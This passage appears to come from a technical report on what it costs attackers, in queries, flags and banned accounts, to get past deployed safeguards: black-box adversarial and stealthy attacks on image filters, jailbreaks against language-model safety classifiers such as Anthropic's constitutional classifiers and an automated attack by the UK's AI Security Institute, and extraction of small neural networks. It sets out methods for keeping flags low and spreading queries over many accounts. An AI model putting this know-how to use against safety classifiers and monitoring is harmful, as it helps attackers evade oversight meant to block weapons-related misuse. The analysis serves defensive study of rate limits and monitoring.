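g_i ≈ [L(x with x_i raised by h) − L(x)] / h

This takes one query for the original picture and one for each of its *d* numbers, so *d* + 1 in all. At the size above, that is 268,204 queries. A more accurate version that moves each number both up and down takes 2*d*, or 536,406.

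All of these queries yield a single gradient. Ilyas and colleagues describe an image-checking service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so one gradient would have cost about $1,280. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) that Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, one gradient takes almost five hours and a 50-step attack takes more than ten days.

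The attacker can avoid measuring every number separately by changing all of them at once in a random pattern *u*, seeing how much the margin moves, and using

[L(x + hu) − L(x)] / h × u

as an estimate of the gradient. It takes two queries. If the entries of *u* are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the estimate is right on average (for small *h*). But any single estimate is mostly noise, with an expected squared length roughly *d* times that of the true gradient.

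Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out what this noise costs. They studied convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and so have no false bottoms where a search can get stuck. After *k* steps, a method that uses gradients gets within about RG/√k of the lowest value, where *R* is the size of the region searched and *G* limits the slope. With pairs of function values instead, the error is about RG√d/√k. Setting each error equal to a target ε gives

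steps with gradients ≈ (RG/ε)²

steps without gradients ≈ d × (RG/ε)²

So the attacker needs *d* times as many steps. At *d* = 268,203, a search that takes 100 steps with gradients would take about 27 million without them, ignoring constant factors. Each of those steps uses two queries. Nesterov's paper, later published in a new version with Spokoiny, similarly concludes that methods without gradients usually need at most *d* times as many steps.

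Duchi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on every function of this kind. Their proof assumes random noise in the function values, whereas a classifier usually gives the same picture the same scores every time. Noiseless answers might have allowed a cleverer method that avoids the factor of *d*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, ruled this out, up to logarithmic factors. For functions with a fixed limit on their slope, in a region of radius 1, any method needs at least about

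d × min(d, 1/ε²) / log(min(d, 1/ε²))

queries. At moderate accuracy this is close to *d*/ε², the same as the best known method. At very high accuracy it levels off near *d*². The factor of *d* is therefore the price of receiving one number per query instead of a whole gradient, and noise isn't the cause.

### Why real attacks need far fewer queries

When Ilyas and colleagues could see all the classifier's scores, their targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. This is about 4% of the queries needed to compute a single gradient by finite differences. They estimated each gradient from 50 queries, adding and subtracting each of 25 random patterns, so the median attack took 231 steps.

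Such an estimate is very poor. On average, 25 random patterns capture 25/268,203 of the gradient's squared length, so a step lowers the margin only about 1% as fast as a step along the true gradient. By this rough calculation, 231 steps lower the margin as much as two or three steps along the true gradient, which was enough because the classifier was so easy to fool.

The theoretical bounds are much higher because they apply to the worst function in a class and require the attacker to get close to its lowest point, while an attacker on a classifier only has to push the margin below zero. The bounds also assume a convex function, so they don't strictly apply to a neural network's margin, which isn't convex. They explain why searching over large inputs takes many queries, but a provider can't use them to guarantee that an attack will take any particular number.

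Attackers can also use the structure of images to shrink the search. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that doesn't estimate gradients. It picks a square at random, shifts each colour within it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if the margin falls, using smaller squares as the attack goes on. Squares work well against networks that process images through small filters, because these networks respond strongly to blocks of uniform change. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, untargeted attacks took on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous method.

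On some standard tests, Square Attack fooled classifiers on more images than white-box attacks that follow the gradient. Some defences make the gradient misleading without making the classifier much harder to fool, and this doesn't affect Square Attack because it searches at random instead of using the gradient. Attackers who have the weights are still at no disadvantage, because they can also run Square Attack on their own machines, with as many queries as they like.

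### When the service returns only a decision

A filter that answers only "allowed" or "blocked" reveals at most one bit per query, so *Q* queries can distinguish at most 2^Q possibilities. If the signs of a gradient's 268,203 entries were unrelated, learning them all would therefore take at least 268,203 queries. This limit applies to any attack strategy, but it doesn't determine how many bits an attack needs, and a lucky first attempt can succeed.

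Most answers give the attacker less than one bit of information. If the attacker is already 99% sure that the filter will block a picture, the answer gives them only 0.08 bits on average. They learn most from pictures that are equally likely to be blocked or allowed, so attacks of this kind use pictures near the boundary between the two decisions.

Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump attack starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the one the attacker wants to use. A binary search finds the classifier's decision boundary between the two pictures. Each query halves the remaining distance, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance (2^10 is 1,024). The program then tries small random changes around that point. It adds up the changes that leave the picture misclassified and subtracts the others to estimate the gradient's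 direction. It takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats.

In 2018, attackers needed far more queries when they couldn't see the classifier's scores. Ilyas and colleagues' attack needed a median of 49,624 queries when it saw only the top label and its score, and it succeeded on 93.6% of pictures. With the label alone, it succeeded on 90% and needed a median of 2.7 million queries, about 234 times as many as with all the scores. It needed so many because it had to replace each missing score with the results of 50 slightly altered copies of the picture. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all the scores and $6,500 with the label alone.

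Better methods then reduced the number of queries needed. In tests reported in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries and a newer attack, RayS, needed 328, both using only the label. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 2.7 million, because the attacks were untargeted and the counts are for reaching a set size of change on half of the pictures. Still, an ordinary customer of an image service might easily send a few hundred queries, and a rate limit would barely delay an attacker who needed so few.

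An attacker can develop a transfer attack on another model without first querying the target, but these attacks often fail. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on a commercial classifier in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

### Counting flagged queries separately

Debenedetti and colleagues objected that counting all queries alike gives the wrong price. A social network doesn't mind if someone uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account after a few banned pictures. They therefore count flagged queries a second time at their own price:

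cost = all queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the cost of sending any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged query. The classifier flagged at least half of the queries in every existing attack tested. This is hard to avoid for an attack that works along the boundary.

An attacker can raise fewer flags by changing how it searches for the boundary. A binary search with ten queries raises about five flags. If the attacker instead starts at the allowed end and moves towards the banned picture in small steps, stopping at the first flag, it raises only one flag but takes up to 1,000 queries. A compromise is to take about 32 large steps followed by 32 small ones, which raises two flags and takes at most 64 queries. Each flag is like a broken egg in the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one or two eggs to break.

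The table gives their counts for untargeted attacks on ImageNet pictures. The attacks in the first five rows limit the overall distance between the original and altered pictures, and those in the last two limit the change to any one number. Stealthy OPT, their version of an older attack called OPT, uses the one-flag kind of search but with up to 10,000 steps. Its total is calculated from the increase they report.

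| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Stealthy OPT | about 1,675,000 | 686 |
| HopSkipJump (limit per number) | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS (limit per number) | 328 | 244 |

OPT needs the most queries of the older attacks, but its stealthy version raises fewer flags than any of them under the same limit. Whether this makes it the best choice depends on how much worse a flag is for the attacker than a query. If one flag counts as 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's total is equivalent to about 955,000 queries and Stealthy OPT's to about 2.4 million. If one flag counts as 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump's total is 9.5 million and Stealthy OPT's is 8.5 million. The totals are equal at a ratio of about 6,300. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's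 published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so it isn't clear which attack has the lower total in practice.

The gain was clearer for RayS. Against a commercial nudity detector, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so on a platform with that rule the attacker would need about 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the stealthy one. These account numbers are estimates, because the detector imposed no penalties. Both versions left visible marks on the pictures.

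*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) continues this work with attacks for cases where a flagged query is worse for the attacker than an unflagged one, but not infinitely worse. It points out that ordinary attacks treat the two alike, while stealthy ones treat a flagged query as infinitely worse and so waste unflagged queries. It puts the waste at millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, more than the roughly 240,000 that the figures for Stealthy OPT imply. Either number is large enough for the provider's ordinary rate limits to matter again.

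### Looking for related queries

A provider can also compare a user's queries with one another. All of these attacks send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users have no reason to do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector that stores each user's past queries and raises an alarm when too many new ones closely resemble them. It can catch an attack even if the classifier labels every picture in it as harmless. Later work found that attackers who adapt to such detectors can often evade them, so they are unreliable on their own.

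Even an imperfect detector makes stealth harder, because avoiding flags takes more queries, and each one adds to the record of queries on the same picture. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of stealth ignores monitoring for such repeated queries. An attacker can still split that record across many accounts.

### What carries over to language models

The one-bit limit applies to any filter that returns only a decision, and language-model customers, like social-media users, can lose their accounts if they are flagged. The gradient calculations apply less well to text, which consists of separate tokens. An attacker can't change a word by 1%, as they could a pixel's brightness, and there is no prompt halfway between an allowed one and a blocked one for a binary search to test.

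Discrete tokens also make the gradient less useful to someone who has the weights. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a white-box attack, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for them. With 20 added tokens and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single-token replacements. The gradient predicts their effects only roughly, so the attack has to run the model on many candidates to see which work. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran this attack with 512 candidates at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 in all.

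The team compared the gradient attack with seven other jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, on three small open-weight models. When another language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were, the gradient attack succeeded in 40 of 150 cases, and a black-box method that rewrote each request in five persuasive ways succeeded in 79. When a trained classifier judged the answers instead, the gradient attack succeeded in 32 cases and the persuasive rewrites in 10, but another black-box method succeeded in 69. The comparison isn't fair, because the attacks had different budgets and the team ran the full experiment only once. But it suggests that an attacker searching for a prompt loses much less without the gradient than one searching for an image. Having a language model's weights helps mainly because the attacker can change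 the model.

Because language models pick tokens at random, the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times with identical wording. In the main test, with one answer per request, none had succeeded. After 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. The 100% came from a program that only looked for stock refusal phrases and counted incoherent text as success. The researchers read the answers informally and estimated the share at about 42%.

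The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers each, while a fictional-scenario prompt succeeded on 32% with one answer. With up to five answers for both, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. Rewriting also had fewer starting points in the second test, which accounts for some of its fall. A success rate is therefore of little use for judging query limits without the number of attempts and the definition of success.

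These counts don't account for detection, because the researchers ran the models themselves. A deployed service may flag each failed attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, 99 of which fail. If the provider flags every failure and bans each account at its third flag, the attack uses up 33 accounts. A hundred identical requests are also easy to link. The next section covers Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards, which show more directly how many attempts people need against a service that monitors for them.

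## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: what attempts cost and what the provider sees

Anthropic protects its strongest models with constitutional classifiers, which screen for a narrow set of dangerous subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company pays people to attack the classifiers and publishes some of the results, so outsiders can estimate how much effort it takes to get past a well-defended service.

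### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, it allows college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Anthropic generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input and another scored the answer after every token, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through. In Anthropic's tests, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

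A 4.4% chance of success would be enough for someone who needs only one answer and can keep trying. But in a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic reasons that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on many forbidden questions without being redesigned for each one.

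Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 40 answers and each attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of success. The attacker needs about 909 attempts, of which 869 fail. If every failure raises a flag and the provider bans an account at its tenth flag, the project uses 87 accounts. With a universal jailbreak that always works, the same project takes 40 queries and might raise no flags.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Some jailbreaks lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to as little as 32%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The drop varied widely between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find ones that reduce the model's performance less.

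### What human attackers achieved in 2025

Before deploying the system, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws). It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people took part actively and spent more than 3,000 hours in total, or about 16 hours each. No one found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed much more computation. An updated version raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

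Anthropic opened the classifiers to public attack in a demonstration in February 2025. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a later paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that people found one fully successful method in more than 3,700 hours of attacks. At an assumed $50 an hour, 3,700 hours of labour would cost $185,000. This is a crude price for a jailbreak, because it combines the hours of beginners and experts, and a single success could easily have come much earlier or later.

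The bounty has continued. By early 2026, Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers were taking part each month. They use dedicated accounts to try to get answers to eight forbidden biology questions, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on their attempts. The bounty also gives anyone who finds a jailbreak a legal buyer. Anthropic watches black markets for signs that jailbreaks are worth more there than it pays.

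### The redesign of January 2026

The first version judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces or get the model to disguise its answer in code words. For example, an answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless without the question that defined the term.

Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange. This more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers, but raised computing costs by 50%. The company then added a cheap first stage, a probe, which is a small classifier that works on the activations the model has already produced while writing. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with the more expensive classifier. The added cost is roughly

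cost of the probe + share of exchanges passed on × cost of the second stage

If the probe used no compute and the second stage added 50% to the compute for each exchange it handled, passing on 2% of exchanges would add 1% overall. Anthropic reports an actual increase of about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

The redesigned system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fewer false alarms also make bans more practical. If a provider banned accounts after ten refusals, an average honest customer would lose their account after about 2,600 queries at the older rate of 0.38%, and after 20,000 at 0.05%. Biologists would reach the limit much sooner, since their ordinary questions are closer to the forbidden ones.

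Red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) then spent over 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give, which was the test for a universal jailbreak. An attack that answered only seven would have failed this strict test but could still help someone.

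### The price of an automated attack

In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack defeated the classifiers after about 660,000 queries costing about $330. The attack had hard-label access, meaning the only feedback it used was whether the service had blocked each query.

At that price, each query cost a twentieth of a cent. Ordinary usage caps would have made little difference. At 4,000 requests a minute, the lowest of the limits given earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, one account could send 660,000 queries in two hours and 45 minutes, and the bill would stay under the lowest monthly spending cap of $500. (An attacker who has to wait for some answers before choosing the next query would take longer.)

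However, AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. AISI says the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. The $330 also excludes the months of work spent developing the attack. One researcher working full-time for three months at $50 an hour would cost about $26,000, nearly 80 times as much as the queries. AISI withheld some details, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

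On standard accounts, a flagged query would be worse for the attacker than an unflagged one, as in the attacks on image classifiers. If half of the queries are flagged and the provider bans an account at its tenth flag, each account lasts about 20 queries and the attack uses up 33,000 accounts. Both values are assumptions, and the table shows how much the number of accounts depends on them.

| Share of queries flagged | Ban after 3 flags | Ban after 10 flags | Ban after 100 flags |
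|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22,000 | 6,600 | 660 |
| 50% | 110,000 | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| 90% | 198,000 | 59,400 | 5,940 |

The lowest figure in the table, 660 accounts, is 300 times smaller than the highest but still far more than an ordinary customer has. An attacker could try to have a smaller share of queries flagged, but with image classifiers that meant sending many more queries in total. A provider that bans accounts only after a hundred flags gives up most of its advantage.

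In the middle case, bans would cost the attacker more than the queries unless accounts cost less than one cent each. The total bill would rise from $330 to $33,330 at $1 per account, and to more than $330,000 at $10.

AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a classifier that judges each exchange separately is hard to defend against such an attack. If the provider could link the accounts in groups of 20 and ban each group at its tenth flag, the attack would use 660,000 accounts, one for every query, instead of 33,000. Even imperfect monitoring could therefore raise the price of the attack more than a large improvement in the classifiers would.

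However, the attacker pays this price only once. The jailbreak also worked on harmful questions that AISI had not used in developing it, so its owner could reuse or sell it. If a hundred people shared the $33,330 equally, each would pay about $333. Later users would need few queries, so rate limits and bans for repeated flags would do little to stop them.

The longer a jailbreak keeps working, the more uses an attacker can spread the cost of finding it over. AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its attack before publication, and both developed countermeasures. Anthropic had earlier estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In early 2026 it knew of none that had become public since May 2025, but it said that fixing the ones found privately had taken longer than it had hoped. A provider can't patch a model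 that an attacker has already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on that copy keeps working.

### What providers disclose about flags and bans

No provider has published the numbers needed to replace the assumptions in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes in general terms how flagged accounts are handled. An account that reaches a set level of risk in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, withdraw some abilities, or suspend or ban the user. The thresholds differ between products and change over time. Publishing them would help honest customers, but it would also let attackers work out how many flags they can trigger before OpenAI acts.

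The same document reports that OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of deliberately difficult test cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, which gives some idea of how often an openly harmful request would raise a flag. If the provider banned accounts at the tenth flag, someone sending cybersecurity requests like these would lose an account after about 12 requests, two or three of which would have got through. This assumes that each request has the same independent chance of detection, which would no longer be true once the attacker had a working jailbreak.

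Many of OpenAI's business customers build products for other people, so one account may send queries from thousands of users. These customers can tag each query with a user identifier, which lets OpenAI act against a single person. Without identifiers, OpenAI has to either tolerate an abuser or cut off everyone who uses the product. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because legitimate security work can look like an attack.

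Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The 33,000 accounts in the example above would be about four days of bans at that rate. The total covers violations of all Anthropic's policies, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it gives little indication of how many bans resulted from the classifiers' flags. It does show that banning tens of thousands of accounts is not unusual on a service of this size.

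Investigators also find cases that develop more slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response.

The companies seem to differ on how useful it is to review past traffic. OpenAI runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 included more powerful offline classifiers, which would look for jailbreaks without having to keep up with live conversations. By early 2026 Anthropic had made this a lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. That decision is in tension with AISI's recommendation, but Anthropic may have been thinking only of searches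 for individual jailbreaks, which differ from searches for hundreds of thousands of related queries.

### How much effort an expert needs

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how long AISI's specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. The main comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Still, AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

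The improvement is uneven across providers and subjects. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' took about five hours. For one well-defended model, jailbreaks took about five hours in biology and 10 minutes on other subjects. Davies also estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to attack. AISI found hardly any relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, which depends mostly on how much the company invests in safeguards.

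Results from 2026 are mostly about cybersecurity, where safeguards must allow much legitimate work. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI improved its defences.

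AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). OpenAI reproduced and countered the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

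AISI's testers had more than ordinary black-box access. They could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. An outside attacker would have none of this and would probably need more time and more queries, each of which could be flagged. The tests show that jailbreaks exist and that experts with this extra access can find them quickly, but they don't measure how much effort a criminal with standard accounts would need.

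Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was also jailbroken, which prompted US export controls. The model returned on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The company kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, so the classifiers still blocked some harmless requests.

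### Access without the classifiers

Some people can use Anthropic's models without these classifiers. In early 2026 they included up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company, users of a US government version on classified networks, and a few hundred others. Since then, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has described two forms of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos. An attacker who steals an exempt user's credentials or passes the vetting does not need a jailbreak.

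The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, by accident, the blocking classifiers also did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people used this access, producing around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers' resistance to 660,000 queries would not have hindered a would-be attacker among them.

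Most attackers are not trying to make weapons, and many can choose a different model. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software designed for authorized security tests, which uses AI agents to search for and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

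This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, because only highly capable states could afford to build their own. Account bans do less to stop attackers who use open models, which need no account, or who buy access from resellers, who replace banned accounts.

According to Martin, the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. When the attacker uses an open model, only the organization under attack can notice that noise.

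## Copying small networks exactly: query bounds and what they assume

Copying a model exactly requires information about all of its weights, so the number of queries grows with the model's size, whereas one lucky query can be enough to get a forbidden answer. For small networks, researchers have developed attacks that recover nearly every weight, and have proved results about how many queries are enough and how many are unavoidable. Most of these results assume much more access than a commercial service gives.

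### A linear model

A linear model multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

To copy a linear model, the attacker first sets every input to zero, and the output is the bias, *b*. They then set one input at a time to 1, keeping the others at zero, and each output is that input's weight plus *b*. Suppose a model with three inputs returns 4 when all of them are zero, and 7, 2 and 4.5 when only the first, second or third is 1. The bias is 4 and the weights are 3, −2 and 0.5. The attacker can now calculate, without another query, that the inputs 2, 1 and 4 give 10.

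Copying a linear model with *d* inputs exactly takes *d* + 1 queries. Fewer can't be enough, because each answer supplies one equation and there are *d* + 1 unknowns. For pictures with 784 pixels, that means 785 queries. If the service turns the score *z* into a probability *p* with the usual logistic formula, the attacker can recover the score by computing z = log(p / (1 − p)). *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tramèr and colleagues used precise confidence values like these to attack deployed models in 2016.

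The query complexity of copying a model is the number of queries needed, as a function of the model's size and the accuracy of the copy. Polynomial complexity grows like a fixed power of the size, while exponential complexity is multiplied by a constant factor each time the size increases by one. For a network of 100 neurons, growth of n³ would mean a million queries, and growth of 2ⁿ would mean about 10³⁰. A working attack gives an upper bound on query complexity, but a provider who wants to rely on a query limit needs a proven lower bound, a number of queries below which no attack can succeed.

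Computers round numbers, so even a very good attack leaves small errors. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore call a copy (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to the original if the two outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. Both values are zero for an exact copy. For an approximate copy, the number of queries needed can depend heavily on how much error is allowed.

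### How bends reveal the weights

A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its input becomes positive, and then its output rises in a straight line. If an attacker moves the input of a ReLU network along a straight line and plots the output, the graph is therefore made of straight segments, with corners where neurons switch on or off. The attacker can find the exact position of a corner by extending the segments on either side until they meet.

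At a corner, the attacker can measure the neuron's weights. They move one input up by a small amount *h*, then down by the same amount, and calculate

f(x + h) + f(x − h) − 2f(x)

All the other neurons are linear near this point, so their contributions cancel, leaving only the neuron that is switching. Suppose it multiplies its two inputs by 2 and −3, and the next layer multiplies its output by 5. With *h* at 0.01, the formula gives 0.10 for the first input and 0.15 for the second. Moving both inputs together gives 0.05, whereas it would give 0.25 if the weights had the same sign. The attacker therefore knows that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −3. Their overall size doesn't matter, because the next layer can be scaled to compensate.

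The attacker still doesn't know the neuron's sign, meaning the side of the corner on which it is active, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) bend by the same amount at zero. For most networks, the 2020 attack had to try the 2ⁿ possible sign combinations for a layer of *n* neurons, which is 4.3 billion for 32 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. These trials take computing time but no queries, so a rate limit doesn't slow them. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine the signs in polynomial time.

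Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output and repeat the procedure on the second layer. The table shows how many queries Carlini and colleagues needed. The layer sizes start with the number of inputs and end with the single output.

| Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 334 |
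| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 30 |

The attack copied the largest network, which was trained to recognise handwritten digits, in less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. At the prices and rate limits of the image services described earlier ($2.40 per thousand queries and 1,800 queries a minute), the same number of queries would cost about $7,100, and the rate limit would extend the attack to 27 hours.

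### What the 2020 attack assumes

The attacker must know the number and size of the layers, be able to send any numbers as inputs, and receive the network's raw output. The network must calculate in 64-bit arithmetic, use only ReLU neurons and have a single output. Carlini and colleagues considered only the ReLU assumption fundamental and expected later work to relax many of the others.

In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked out the layer structure of small image networks from the attack's own measurements. Copying one of these networks took less than three minutes and about 1.5 million queries, of which about 214,000 were enough to recover the structure.

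Precision is harder to do without, because the attack subtracts nearly equal numbers. Numbers have about 16 significant digits in 64-bit arithmetic, but three or four at most in 16-bit arithmetic. If the output in the example above had been around 1,000, differences of 0.05 to 0.15 would have disappeared in 16-bit rounding. The attacker can't recover the missing digits by calculating more precisely, because the service never sent them. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the polynomial-time attacks don't apply to its larger image models, which use 16-bit arithmetic. Large language models commonly run at 16 bits or fewer.

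Deep networks were harder to copy than early results suggested. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters. But Liu and colleagues point out that this experiment started with the weights already known apart from their signs. In practice, attacks on networks of similar width had stalled at about the third layer. Corners caused by later layers looked like corners of the layer under attack, and the equations for the weights often had too little information to give a single solution.

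Liu and colleagues found ways around both problems and recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight neurons. The copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. This was the first complete attack of its kind to run in polynomial time, but it still needed raw 64-bit outputs.

### A guarantee for one hidden layer

These attacks work on the networks their designers tried, but some other network might defeat them. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, proved that an attacker can approximately copy every network with one hidden layer. For a network with *d* inputs and *k* neurons, their algorithm finds a copy whose average squared error over normally distributed random inputs is at most ε. The number of queries is polynomial in *d*, *k*, 1/ε and the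 limits on the sizes of the weights and biases.

The guarantee is approximate because exact copying can be arbitrarily hard. Their example uses three neurons that cancel almost everywhere:

F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ)

With *a* at 0.5 and δ at 0.001, the function is zero except between 0.5 and 0.501, where it rises to 0.0005 and falls back. An attacker who looks for corners by binary search compares the slopes at the two ends and in the middle, finds zero each time, and cannot tell which half to search. Finding the bump by testing evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 takes about 1,000 queries, and a bump a thousandth as wide would take about a million.

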